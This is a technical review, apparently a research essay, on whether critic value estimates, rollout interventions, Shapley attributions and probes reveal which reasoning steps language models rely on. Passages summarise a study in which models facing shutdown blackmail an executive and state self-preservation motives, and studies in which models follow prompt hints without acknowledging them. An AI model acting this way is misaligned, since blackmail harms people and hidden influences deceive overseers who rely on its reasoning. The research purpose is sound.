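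In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object that the divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the divergence. They instead use an advantage with a different reward, which is 1 if a rollout ends in the same answer as the original response, right or wrong. This measure, which they call self-advantage, is +0.43 for the invented switch to 418, so changing the reward solves the problem of wrong answers. The correct product still gets only +0.014, because self-advantage, too, compares a step with the usual choice.

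Du and colleagues agree that a step can be logically necessary and have zero advantage. They argue that zero is the correct value because the step adds no new information about the policy's final outcome. That is a good reason to use advantage for prediction, but not for measuring reliance, since a policy can depend on a step's result even when that result was predictable.

### Removing an idea as well as a sentence

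Macar and colleagues also remove a sentence's content wherever it reappears. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of removal its content survives. Their stricter importance score uses the same divergence as before, but keeps only rollouts in which nothing similar to the sentence appears later.

Macar and colleagues tried it on a blackmail scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down at five o'clock. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Many of the responses contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to state the motive.

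Sentences stating the motive were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. They scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter importance measure, while sentences containing the blackmail plan scored higher. The simpler score, which checks only the replacement sentence, was similar for every kind of sentence, so it didn't distinguish the stated motive from the plan.

The stricter score loses some of the protection of the lottery argument, which holds when rollouts are chosen by their randomly drawn first new sentence but not when they are chosen by what the model wrote later. A model that moves away from blackmail for some unrelated reason will also stop writing blackmail plans, so the rollouts without such plans would contain little blackmail even if the deleted sentence had no effect. The scores for plans may therefore be too high. The result for self-preservation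 is safer, since this kind of selection is more likely to create an apparent effect than to hide one.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to pause. Sentences written by hand or copied from other responses barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4 per cent of its own. An experiment that inserts unnatural text can therefore make a policy look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

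### Necessity and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues replace a step with a faulty version and have a model write the rest again. In full, their combined measure of necessity and sufficiency is

PNS = Pr( right with the original chain, wrong with the altered chain )

Nobody can observe both outcomes in a single run, so they assume that the original chain is certain to succeed and measure the change in success as 1 minus the altered chain's success rate. The assumption is reasonable for a complete chain that already contains the right answer, but the measure then compares a finished success with a fresh attempt, which differ in more than the altered step.

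Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, whatever it writes at its third step. The intervention effect of that step is then zero. But in every successful response, the formula gives the step a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because half of the fresh attempts fail for unrelated reasons. On a problem that the policy solves 17 per cent of the time, an irrelevant step would score 0.83. The formula would avoid this error if it subtracted the altered chain's success rate from the success rate just after the step, instead of from 1.

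The error may have affected their results. Yu and colleagues removed low-scoring steps from the solutions of a 72-billion-parameter model. On the easy problems of GSM8K, the average solution shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 per cent. On AIME problems, where the model's initial accuracy was 16.7 per cent, the average solution shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The difference between 2.0 and 12.3 steps exaggerates the difference in reliance, because the formula makes all steps look necessary on hard problems and the method prunes only chains that reach the right answer. Harder problems probably do need more of their steps, though.

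A perfect critic's curve stays flat at irrelevant steps, but it understates the importance of necessary steps that the policy almost always gets right.

### Steps that models write but do not use

Large models also write many steps that seem to have no influence on their answers. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by altering a number in one step, stopping the model there and measuring the probability it gave to the answer from its full response. They then repeated the test with altered numbers in all the earlier steps, to see whether the intact step could return the model to its original answer. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects.

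On MATH, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 per cent of the steps of the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4 per cent scored above 0.3.

These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning is unused. The test forces an immediate answer, so a step that prepares for later work, such as deciding to convert 66666 to decimal, can score near zero. A model may also ignore an altered number because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Zhao and colleagues did find that a 120-billion-parameter model kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps and asked it to answer from the rest. However, the remaining steps may repeat results from the deleted ones, so this shows only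 that the model can answer without reading the deleted steps. It may still have needed them to write the solution.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to deletion in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*. They also object to regenerating text, because the model may compensate for the change. Instead, they change the model's weights. For each step, they train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step after the text before it. A second training term keeps the copy's behaviour on other reasoning close to the original's. They then score the step by comparing how confident the two models are, given only the preceding text, in the answer the original would give at that point. Training that used these scores to discourage less important steps shortened responses by up to 62 per cent and raised average accuracy.

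Li and colleagues' method measures a different kind of reliance, namely whether the weights that produce a step also support an answer the model could already give. The step itself is absent when they compare the two models, so the score can't show whether the model reads the step after writing it. The altered models did about equally well on unrelated problems after changes to high-scoring and low-scoring steps, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of step.

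They also argue that measures based on the value of a prefix may undervalue preparatory steps that have not yet improved the predicted answer. This is true if the measure requires the policy to answer immediately. But a value estimated from full rollouts includes the later benefits of preparation, so it rises as soon as the policy takes a useful preparatory step that it might not have taken.

A model's internal activity can also indicate when it settles on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's hidden states, to predict the model's final answers to multiple-choice questions. They also made the models answer early, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

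On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the text indicated a choice. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 per cent confident in one option from the start, yet DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. Stopping the model once the probe reached 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the answers depended more on the written reasoning.

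This probe resembles a value head on the policy's own network, but it predicts which option the model will choose instead of whether the answer will be right. Like a value head, it can predict accurately before the model has found the answer, because a policy that reliably works out the right answer is predictable. The forced answers provide evidence of whether the model has already found it, because a model that can give its final answer immediately doesn't need the remaining text to work it out.

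The chance of a right answer at the first step of a response includes the benefit of all the reasoning still to come. Du and colleagues classified responses by how this chance changed along the way. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it stayed above one half in 24 per cent of responses without thinking mode and in 61 per cent with it. They conclude that thinking helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the chance may be high at the first step because the model is about to think at length and usually succeeds when it does.

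A perfect critic's curve would stay near 1 while DeepSeek-R1 repeated a correct answer. It would also stay near 1 while another model worked through a long calculation that the model almost never got wrong.

### Influences that models do not write down

A response can also leave out something that changed the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found 10,276 responses influenced by hints. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these responses, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A language model judged what counted as an acknowledgement. A second scoring method gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 97.6 per cent, so the exact rates depend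 on the scoring method.

The hint is part of the prompt, so a critic's first estimate already includes the hint's expected effect. If the hint favours a wrong answer, a perfect critic's first estimate would be lower than it would be without the hint. A reader who has only the hinted response can't see that difference. The reader could find it by running the critic on both prompts, but would first have to suspect the hint.

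Du and colleagues tested such a prompt on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with thinking on, using 100 descriptions of everyday conflicts in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. A cue in the prompt suggested the opposite. The model agreed with the cue's verdict in 37 per cent of cases without the cue and 95 per cent with it. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it had changed the chance of the original answer by more than 0.1. Of the responses without the cue, 58 per cent had at least one such step, compared with 15 per cent of those with it. So in many responses with the cue, no step changed the chance of the final answer much, even if it mentioned the cue.

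Du and colleagues call this kind of reasoning uninformative. The flat values show that the cue made the answer predictable, but not whether the model went straight from the cue to the answer or reached it through reasoning that the cue had shaped.

Macar and colleagues separated these possibilities by moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint towards a wrong answer raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They pasted its first sentence under the unhinted question and ran 100 rollouts, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. As they added sentences, the model chose the wrong answer more often, usually gradually. The hint had therefore influenced the text, and the text could influence the answer without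 the hint. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often in the hinted responses.

In a case like this, many small decisions about which facts to recall and when to stop checking together lead to a wrong answer. A perfect critic's value estimates might decline gradually, so someone looking for the one step that went wrong would find no large drop.

Averaging value changes over many responses can still help researchers uncover such influences. In a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues measured how much each sentence changed the probability of an interview, which is a true value change with "interview" as the reward. They sampled 500 responses for each combination of résumé and candidate name, and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that the model wrote more often for Black women than for White men tended to raise the probability of an interview more, with a correlation of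 0.25. Across eight résumés, differences in how often the model wrote particular sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between the two groups, although the result was statistically significant for only five résumés. The model hardly ever mentioned ethnicity or gender in its responses, so researchers could not have found this bias from any single value curve.

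### The closest test of critics against measured importance

The most direct test of a value curve would use a policy and the critic trained with it, and compare the change in the critic's value estimate at each sentence with the effect of intervening on that sentence. A limited literature search found no such study. The rollout audits of critics compare estimates with measured success rates, and the experiments that replace sentences don't involve critics.

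The closest study is by Du and colleagues, who sampled responses to 180 mathematics problems from small Qwen3 models and ran 50 rollouts from every step. To reduce false alarms from noise, they looked for lasting shifts in the success rate along the response rather than testing each step separately. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 per cent of the steps that the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote without thinking mode.

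Similar sentences could differ greatly in importance. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues then trained four critics to predict the measured values and ranked the steps by the changes in the critics' predictions. The critics were language models with added regression heads, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The scores below measure how well the rankings put consequential steps first. A perfect ranking would score 1, but noise in the rollouts limits the score that even a perfect critic could reach.

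| Ranking of steps | Responses with a wrong answer | Responses with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Limit set by noise | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

The critics were much better than chance on wrong responses but poor on right ones. The result for wrong responses may overstate the critics' ability, because the consequential step in those responses is often the one that gives the answer, which is easy to recognize. Larger critics did little better than small ones. When the reward was for a right answer, as in ordinary critic training, the results were worse for both kinds of response.

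These critics also had more to learn from than critics in PPO training, because they were trained on measured values at every step instead of one outcome per response. An ordinary critic would therefore probably do no better. But Du and colleagues used advantages to define importance, so even a critic with a perfect score would miss steps that the policy relies on and almost always writes.

The missing comparison would take fairly little compute, because Bogdan and colleagues have already sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence of their 20 responses. Someone could fit a critic to the same model, using other problems, and check whether the critic's estimates change most at the sentences with the highest scores. Twenty responses would be too few for a firm conclusion, but they contain close to 3,000 sentences, enough to show whether the agreement is strong for plans and doubts and weak for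 calculations, as the factor 1 − p predicts.

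## Explaining a value estimate and explaining a decision

A value curve shows where an estimate rose, but not which parts of the text made it rise. Reading (b) divides one estimate among the preceding tokens to find those parts. If a number in the problem accounts for much of the estimate, a reader may conclude that the policy used that number. Most research on this inference concerns game-playing agents, because researchers can often calculate the exact value of every situation in a small game.

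### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. Suppose the parties join the "yes" side in a random order. The first to join can't pass the vote alone, the second always completes a majority, and the third adds nothing. Each party is equally likely to come second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

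In general, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ g(C and i) − g(C) ]

where C is the set of players who joined before i and g is the result that a set of players achieves. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule meets four conditions of fairness. One condition is that the shares add up to the whole result, and another is that a player who never changes the result gets nothing.

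To explain a value estimate, researchers treat the features of the input (coordinates, squares on a board or tokens) as players in a game and the estimate as the result. They must also decide what the estimate would be if some features were hidden. Beechey and colleagues average the estimates over all situations that match the visible features, giving more weight to those the agent meets more often.

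### Two games in which the credit misleads

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek apply this method to a grid with two rows of two squares and a goal beyond the upper row. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and reaching the goal adds 10. The best move is north in every square. An agent that always goes north earns a total of 8 from the lower row, which is two moves from the goal, and 9 from the upper row.

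Suppose the agent is in the lower row. If both coordinates are hidden, the average value of going north is 8.5. Revealing the vertical coordinate, y, lowers the average to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate, x, is visible. Revealing x never changes the average. The Shapley value is therefore −0.5 for y and 0 for x.

This correctly explains the estimate, because the agent is further from the goal than average. But y doesn't affect the agent's decision, which would be north in either row. It doesn't affect the agent's success either, since an agent that couldn't see y would still go north and earn 8.

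A critic for a language model could produce the same pattern. Suppose a prompt includes a remark that the problem was the last one in an olympiad, and the critic's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because the policy rarely solves such problems. The policy might write exactly the same solution without the remark. An attribution of the estimate would still give the remark a large negative score, which would reflect the problem's difficulty rather than how the policy solves it.

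Tic-tac-toe leads to the opposite mistake. The agent plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent and receives −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line, and those two squares determine the agent's move because it has to block. But the agent always draws, so the value is 0 in every position it reaches. Hiding squares never changes the average value, so all nine squares get a Shapley value of zero.

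A step that the policy almost always writes barely moves a value curve, just as a threat does no damage to an agent that always blocks it. If a language model almost always solves a certain kind of problem, a perfect critic's estimate will be near 1 whatever numbers the problem contains. The numbers would then get almost no credit, although the model needs them to work out the answer.

Beechey and colleagues conclude that Shapley values of a value function explain it as a predictor and have no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. That is too strong for some agents, because their value estimates cause their decisions. A Q-learning agent, for example, estimates the return of every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even then, the decision depends on how the estimates compare, and north has the highest estimate in both rows of the grid. The objection is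 harder to answer for a language model trained with PPO, which doesn't use its critic when it generates text.

### The road sign

Explaining what an agent does also differs from explaining how well it does. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where the left and right turns lead to its destination equally fast. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign fully explains the turn but does not affect the agent's performance.

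The 2025 paper turns this into a numerical example. A car reaches two junctions, each with a sign that shows a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Both turns are equally good at the first junction, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Each action gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. The car follows the direction on the sign, ignores the distance, and turns at random if it can't see the direction.

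The table gives Shapley values for three things one might want to explain. The values for the prediction were calculated for the two junctions with the same averaging method as for the grid.

| Feature | Probability of the turn taken | Return the car earns | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign: direction | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First sign: distance | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second sign: direction | +0.5 | +5 | +0.25 |
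| Second sign: distance | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

The distance never influences the car, but it gets as much credit for the prediction as the direction does, because either feature is enough to identify the junction. An attribution from a critic's estimate belongs in the last column, while someone who wants to know why a policy chose one method over another needs the kind of attribution in the first column.

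Beechey and colleagues calculate the return column by hiding a feature from the agent at one junction, letting it act on what remains and measuring the resulting return. Experiments that delete or replace a reasoning step and let the policy continue follow the same principle. An attribution from the value function does not let the agent act on the changed input.

### Credit for a token that the critic ignores

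A Shapley value depends on how the researcher hides tokens, even when it is used to explain only the critic. Suppose a simple critic outputs 1 if a response contains a boxed answer and 0 if it doesn't. Half of all responses contain a box, and the same half contain the phrase "final answer". With both features hidden, the average estimate is 0.5. Revealing either one raises it to 1, and then revealing the other doesn't change it. The box and the phrase therefore each get a Shapley value of 0.25, although the critic's output doesn't depend on the phrase.

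The usual alternative fills each gap with text drawn independently of the visible part. The box would then get 0.5 and the phrase 0, which matches how the critic works. But this method creates responses with the phrase but no box, which never occur, and a real critic's output on such text may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the first method and stress that users need to understand its assumptions. The two methods could give very different results in written reasoning, where later sentences repeat and depend on earlier ones.

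### One network, two maps

These examples use exact value functions. A trained network could, in principle, use the same features for its value estimate and its decisions. This seems likely for the agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), because a single network produced both outputs. The network processed each frame, combined it with a memory of earlier frames and produced a list of 256 numbers. One final layer turned that list into a score for each action and a value estimate.

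They blurred a small patch of the frame and recorded how much each output changed. If I is the original frame and I′ the frame with the blurred patch, the importance of the patch is

for the policy: ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

for the value: ½(v(I) − v(I′))²

where u is the list of action scores. Repeating this across the frame gives a map for each output.

The regions that mattered most to the policy were generally very different from those that mattered most to the value. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the policy's map came to highlight mainly the ball and paddle. The value's map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks that would soon earn many points. In Space Invaders, the policy's map highlighted the next alien to shoot, while the value's map still included one that the agent had just destroyed and moved to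 the new target only shortly before the reward.

The final layer explains how this can happen. Write h for the 256 numbers, w for the weights that produce the value, and uₐ for the weights that produce the score of action a. If a blur changes h by Δh, then

change in value = w·Δh

change in preference for action a over action b = (uₐ − u_b)·Δh

The design does not require w to point in the same direction as uₐ − u_b. One part of h can represent how soon a reward is likely to arrive, and another part can represent which side the ball will land on. The value can then depend mostly on the first part, while the choice of action depends mostly on the second.

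The evidence is mainly visual, since Greydanus and colleagues described selected frames without measuring how much the maps overlapped. Their policy formula also counts a patch as important if blurring it raises every action score by the same amount, even though the action probabilities stay the same. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from regions that don't affect the agent's choices. Still, a shared network doesn't guarantee that one map can replace the other.

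### An agent that stopped seeing buzzsaws

The best evidence for value attribution comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. Researchers trained a network with PPO for about two billion time steps. As in the Atari agents, the value and the action scores shared every layer of the network except the last. The coin was the only reward, so the value estimated the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for time.

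They used integrated gradients to trace the value back to a layer in the middle of the network. This method raises the layer's activity gradually from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each part changes the output along the way. They then grouped the results into a few directions in the layer's activity. One responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left.

To test whether the agent used these features, which even a convincing map would not have shown, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw direction. They then ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. They did the same for enemies moving left. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

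| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and did not measurably harm the agent's other abilities. The second edit also raised failures from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around after the agent fails to notice them. The researchers had started their attribution from the value estimate, and it led them to features that controlled behaviour.

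In the grid, the same kind of explanation picked out an irrelevant coordinate. Much of the difference comes from the task. A buzzsaw lowers the chance of success and also requires a jump, so the same feature is useful for predicting and for acting, whereas the y coordinate changes only the prediction. The shared network also mattered, because the edit removed the buzzsaw direction from both the policy and the value. With a separate critic, the same edit would have left the agent's play unchanged.

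The attribution suggested which features to test, and the edit showed that the policy relied on them. If the attribution had identified a feature such as the y coordinate instead, the edit would not have changed the agent's moves, which would have revealed the error.

Other results from the same research show that the value estimate can change while the agent's behaviour does not. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network responded to the agent's own crouching figure as if it were a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single frame and left the agent's behaviour unchanged. An attribution would correctly explain the nine-point fall without identifying anything that changed what the agent did.

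The method also missed some of what the agent used. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, compared with 12.76 per cent after the edit. By this measure, the edit removed only about 39 per cent of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. Further edits raised this to at most about 50 per cent without harming other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A feature's absence from the map is therefore weak evidence that the policy doesn't use it.

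The sign of an attribution can mislead too. The buzzsaw feature sometimes had a positive score right next to a negative one. The researchers suspect that correlated features cause this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 per cent there, the network can add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, but in the second case the wall gets a negative score even though it appears where the value rises.

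Useful attributions also depend on varied training. When trained on only 100 levels, the agent completed almost all of them but fewer than two thirds of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly with time, as if the network had memorized how long each level took, and the attributions fell on irrelevant background objects. Critics for language models may have a similar problem, since they can memorize how often the policy solves each training prompt.

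### Reading the value from the policy's own states

Many reasoning models are trained without a critic. When there is a critic, it is usually a separate model, so attributing its value estimate identifies features only in the critic, which doesn't generate the text. Researchers would have to find a matching feature in the policy before they could test it as the CoinRun researchers did. Reading the value from the policy's own hidden states would remove this obstacle.

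Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, do this with a method called POISE. They fit a linear probe, a weighted sum, to the policy's hidden states near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, and to its average uncertainty about the next token, all of which the policy produces anyway. On mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter policy, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.870 with measured success rates, compared with 0.676 for a separate critic as large as the policy. Across 20 combinations of policy and task, including a 120-billion-parameter model, the probe had the higher correlation in 18.

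The comparison favours the probe, because the critic received only the prompt while the probe also used a complete response. In a similar test with hidden states from the prompt alone, the probe's correlation fell to 0.569, lower than the separate critic's. Uncertainty alone had a correlation of 0.780. Much of what the probe picks up may therefore be signs of difficulty, such as hesitation in the text, that appear only once the policy has tried the problem.

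POISE also can't produce a value curve. It predicts one number for each prompt, the success rate over all responses, and Choi and colleagues leave values for individual tokens to future work. During training, they take the prediction for one response from the hidden states of another response to the same prompt. This avoids the bias that can distort the policy's updates when a baseline depends on the response it helps to judge. When they used the same response instead, the average score on seven sets of maths problems was 40.7, compared with 50.1 for the full method. POISE shows that the policy's hidden states contain information about its chances of success, but it doesn't identify the steps on which those chances depend.

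### Deriving the value from the policy's probabilities

A closer link between values and decisions would be a value that consists of the policy's own choices. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, start from a form of training that rewards success but penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model. The size of the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy under this rule, π*, gives each token the probability

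π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( Q*(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

where Q* is the average return after the token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the average over all tokens removes Z and leaves

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = β·ln( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − β·KL(s)

The left-hand side is the advantage, so at the optimum one could calculate every true value change by comparing the two models' probabilities, without a critic or rollouts. An attribution for this quantity would also explain the policy directly, or at least how its preferences differ from the reference model's.

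But the identity holds only for the best policy, and the method uses the current policy instead. A probability can't exceed 1, so the implied rise at a token is at most β·ln(1/π_ref), which is small at the published setting of β = 0.0005. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.0023. For the product 17 × 20 = 340, treated as one token with a probability of 0.98, it is about 0.00001. Rollouts have shown rises of 0.4 across a single short step. The formula could reproduce such a rise only if the reference model had given the step a probability of almost zero.

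Small values do no harm in training, because Kang and colleagues rescale the advantages before updating the policy. The relative sizes are also uncertain, because the loss that brings in the reward depends only on the sum of the implied changes over a response. It compares this sum with the final reward, measured against the group's average, and many different curves have the same sum. Policies trained this way averaged 39.5 per cent on four sets of maths problems, compared with 37.4 for GRPO, in single runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. The experiments did not compare the implied values with rollouts.

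A separate critic's output may be a reasonable value estimate, but it doesn't come from the policy. VIMPO derives its estimate from the policy, but there is little reason to treat that estimate as a value before training reaches the optimum.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

Suppose a small network receives the coordinates x and y in the grid and has learned to output "north" every time. Its first layer still contains y. If y is 1 in the lower row and 2 in the upper row, a probe that computes 7 + y will predict the value perfectly, as 8 or 9, even though the network's decisions don't depend on y. A probe learns its own weights, so it can use information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

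A language model's hidden states represent a great deal about the text, including its topic, its length and signs of confusion, which all help to predict success. A probe can combine these features into a good estimate even if the policy never combines them. This applies both to POISE and to a value head added to a finished model. Training a shared network on the value error may make the information easier to read, but it doesn't make the policy use it.

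In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tried to find out whether a model uses such information. They trained a small probe to predict success from a layer's hidden state, then kept only the "neurons" (single numbers in that state) that the probe weighted most heavily. Fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's neurons were enough to predict success about as well as the full set.

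They then set the top 1 per cent of these value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 37.0 and 1.2 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing a random 1 per cent left accuracy between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen by a probe for the next token, a task unrelated to reward, did equally little harm. The researchers also tested factual recall in the layer where the damage was smallest. Accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one set of questions and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another.

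This shows that the model needed these neurons to reason well, but not that it needed an estimate of its own success. One neuron can carry several kinds of information, and setting it to zero removes all of them. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and warn that the selected neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity, and those neurons could matter for other reasons. Performance on factual questions may also have held up because the answers are short. A slight disturbance at every token can ruin a solution of several hundred tokens but leave a one-word answer intact.

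It is also unclear how much these neurons reveal about the policy's judgement. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it would fail, the neurons ranked the first higher 67 per cent of the time before the model had written anything, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone was right 62 per cent of the time, and for one model it did better than the neurons on both sets.

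A second probe came closer to a value curve. It predicted how much each paragraph had changed the success rate measured with rollouts, and it also needed only a small set of neurons. When the researchers used it to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each point, average accuracy on MATH problems was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random choices. The policy's hidden states therefore contain some information about which paragraphs help. But the researchers trained and evaluated the probe only on paragraphs that had changed the success rate by more than 0.3, so it is unknown how well it detects smaller changes.

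### Which intervention would tell

The CoinRun edits were informative because they caused the specific failures that the attribution predicted. A general collapse in reasoning is much harder to interpret. A better experiment on a language model would change the value that a probe reads from the policy while changing the rest of the hidden state as little as possible.

For a linear probe with v = w·h, a researcher can replace the hidden state h with

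h′ = h + c·w/‖w‖²

The probe's reading then changes by exactly c, and everything at right angles to w stays the same. With c = −0.5, for example, a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.3. The researcher would let the policy continue from the same text and check whether it expresses doubt, backtracks or switches method more often. If its behaviour stays the same, the policy probably doesn't use the information in that direction, although it may have another copy elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent did for buzzsaws. Pushes of the same size in random directions would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues have already changed models' decisions to call a tool by pushing their internal activity, so such an experiment is practical.

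A clear effect would show that the policy responds to something like an estimate of its chances of success, but not that it relied on the step where the estimate rose. This is because a policy can use the result of a calculation without using any estimate of success.

To connect the two, the researcher could replace the step and let the policy continue, then repeat the run with the probe's reading restored to its original level. If this restores the original behaviour, the step influenced the policy at least partly through that estimate. If the policy still behaves differently, it relied on something else in the step. In the multiplication of 17 × 24, a policy given a wrong product in place of 340 would probably still reach a wrong answer even with the reading restored to 0.81, because it needs 340 to finish the calculation.

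## What the dispute over attention as explanation implies for critics

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights show what a model relies on, as many had assumed. A network with attention combines the words of a text by taking a weighted average of their hidden states. Word t has a hidden state hₜ and a positive weight αₜ, the weights add up to 1, and the next layer receives Σ αₜhₜ. The network computes the weights from the text. If a heat map of the weights highlights "waste" in a film review, a reader may conclude that this word made the model classify the review as negative.

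Most models studied in that dispute had one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A current language model has hundreds of attention heads or more, each with its own weights at every token. The measurements from those older models are therefore weak evidence about current ones, but several of the arguments also apply to critics.

### Two tests that attention failed

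In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for a faithful explanation. Attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews from IMDb, the BiLSTM's attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was about 0.1. A simpler network that processed each word separately reached about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the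 BiLSTM mixes words together. Its hidden state at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone.

For the second condition, they shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction nearly the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are strong evidence of the disease. When the model had predicted diabetes, moving its attention to other words usually changed the prediction.

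Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are not a ground truth, so low agreement with them doesn't prove that attention is at fault. Critics can be tested more clearly, because rollouts measure the quantity a critic estimates. Liang and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between estimated and measured changes for about 90 per cent of steps. This is therefore stronger evidence against ordinary critics than the agreement of 0.37 was against attention.

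### Which alternatives count

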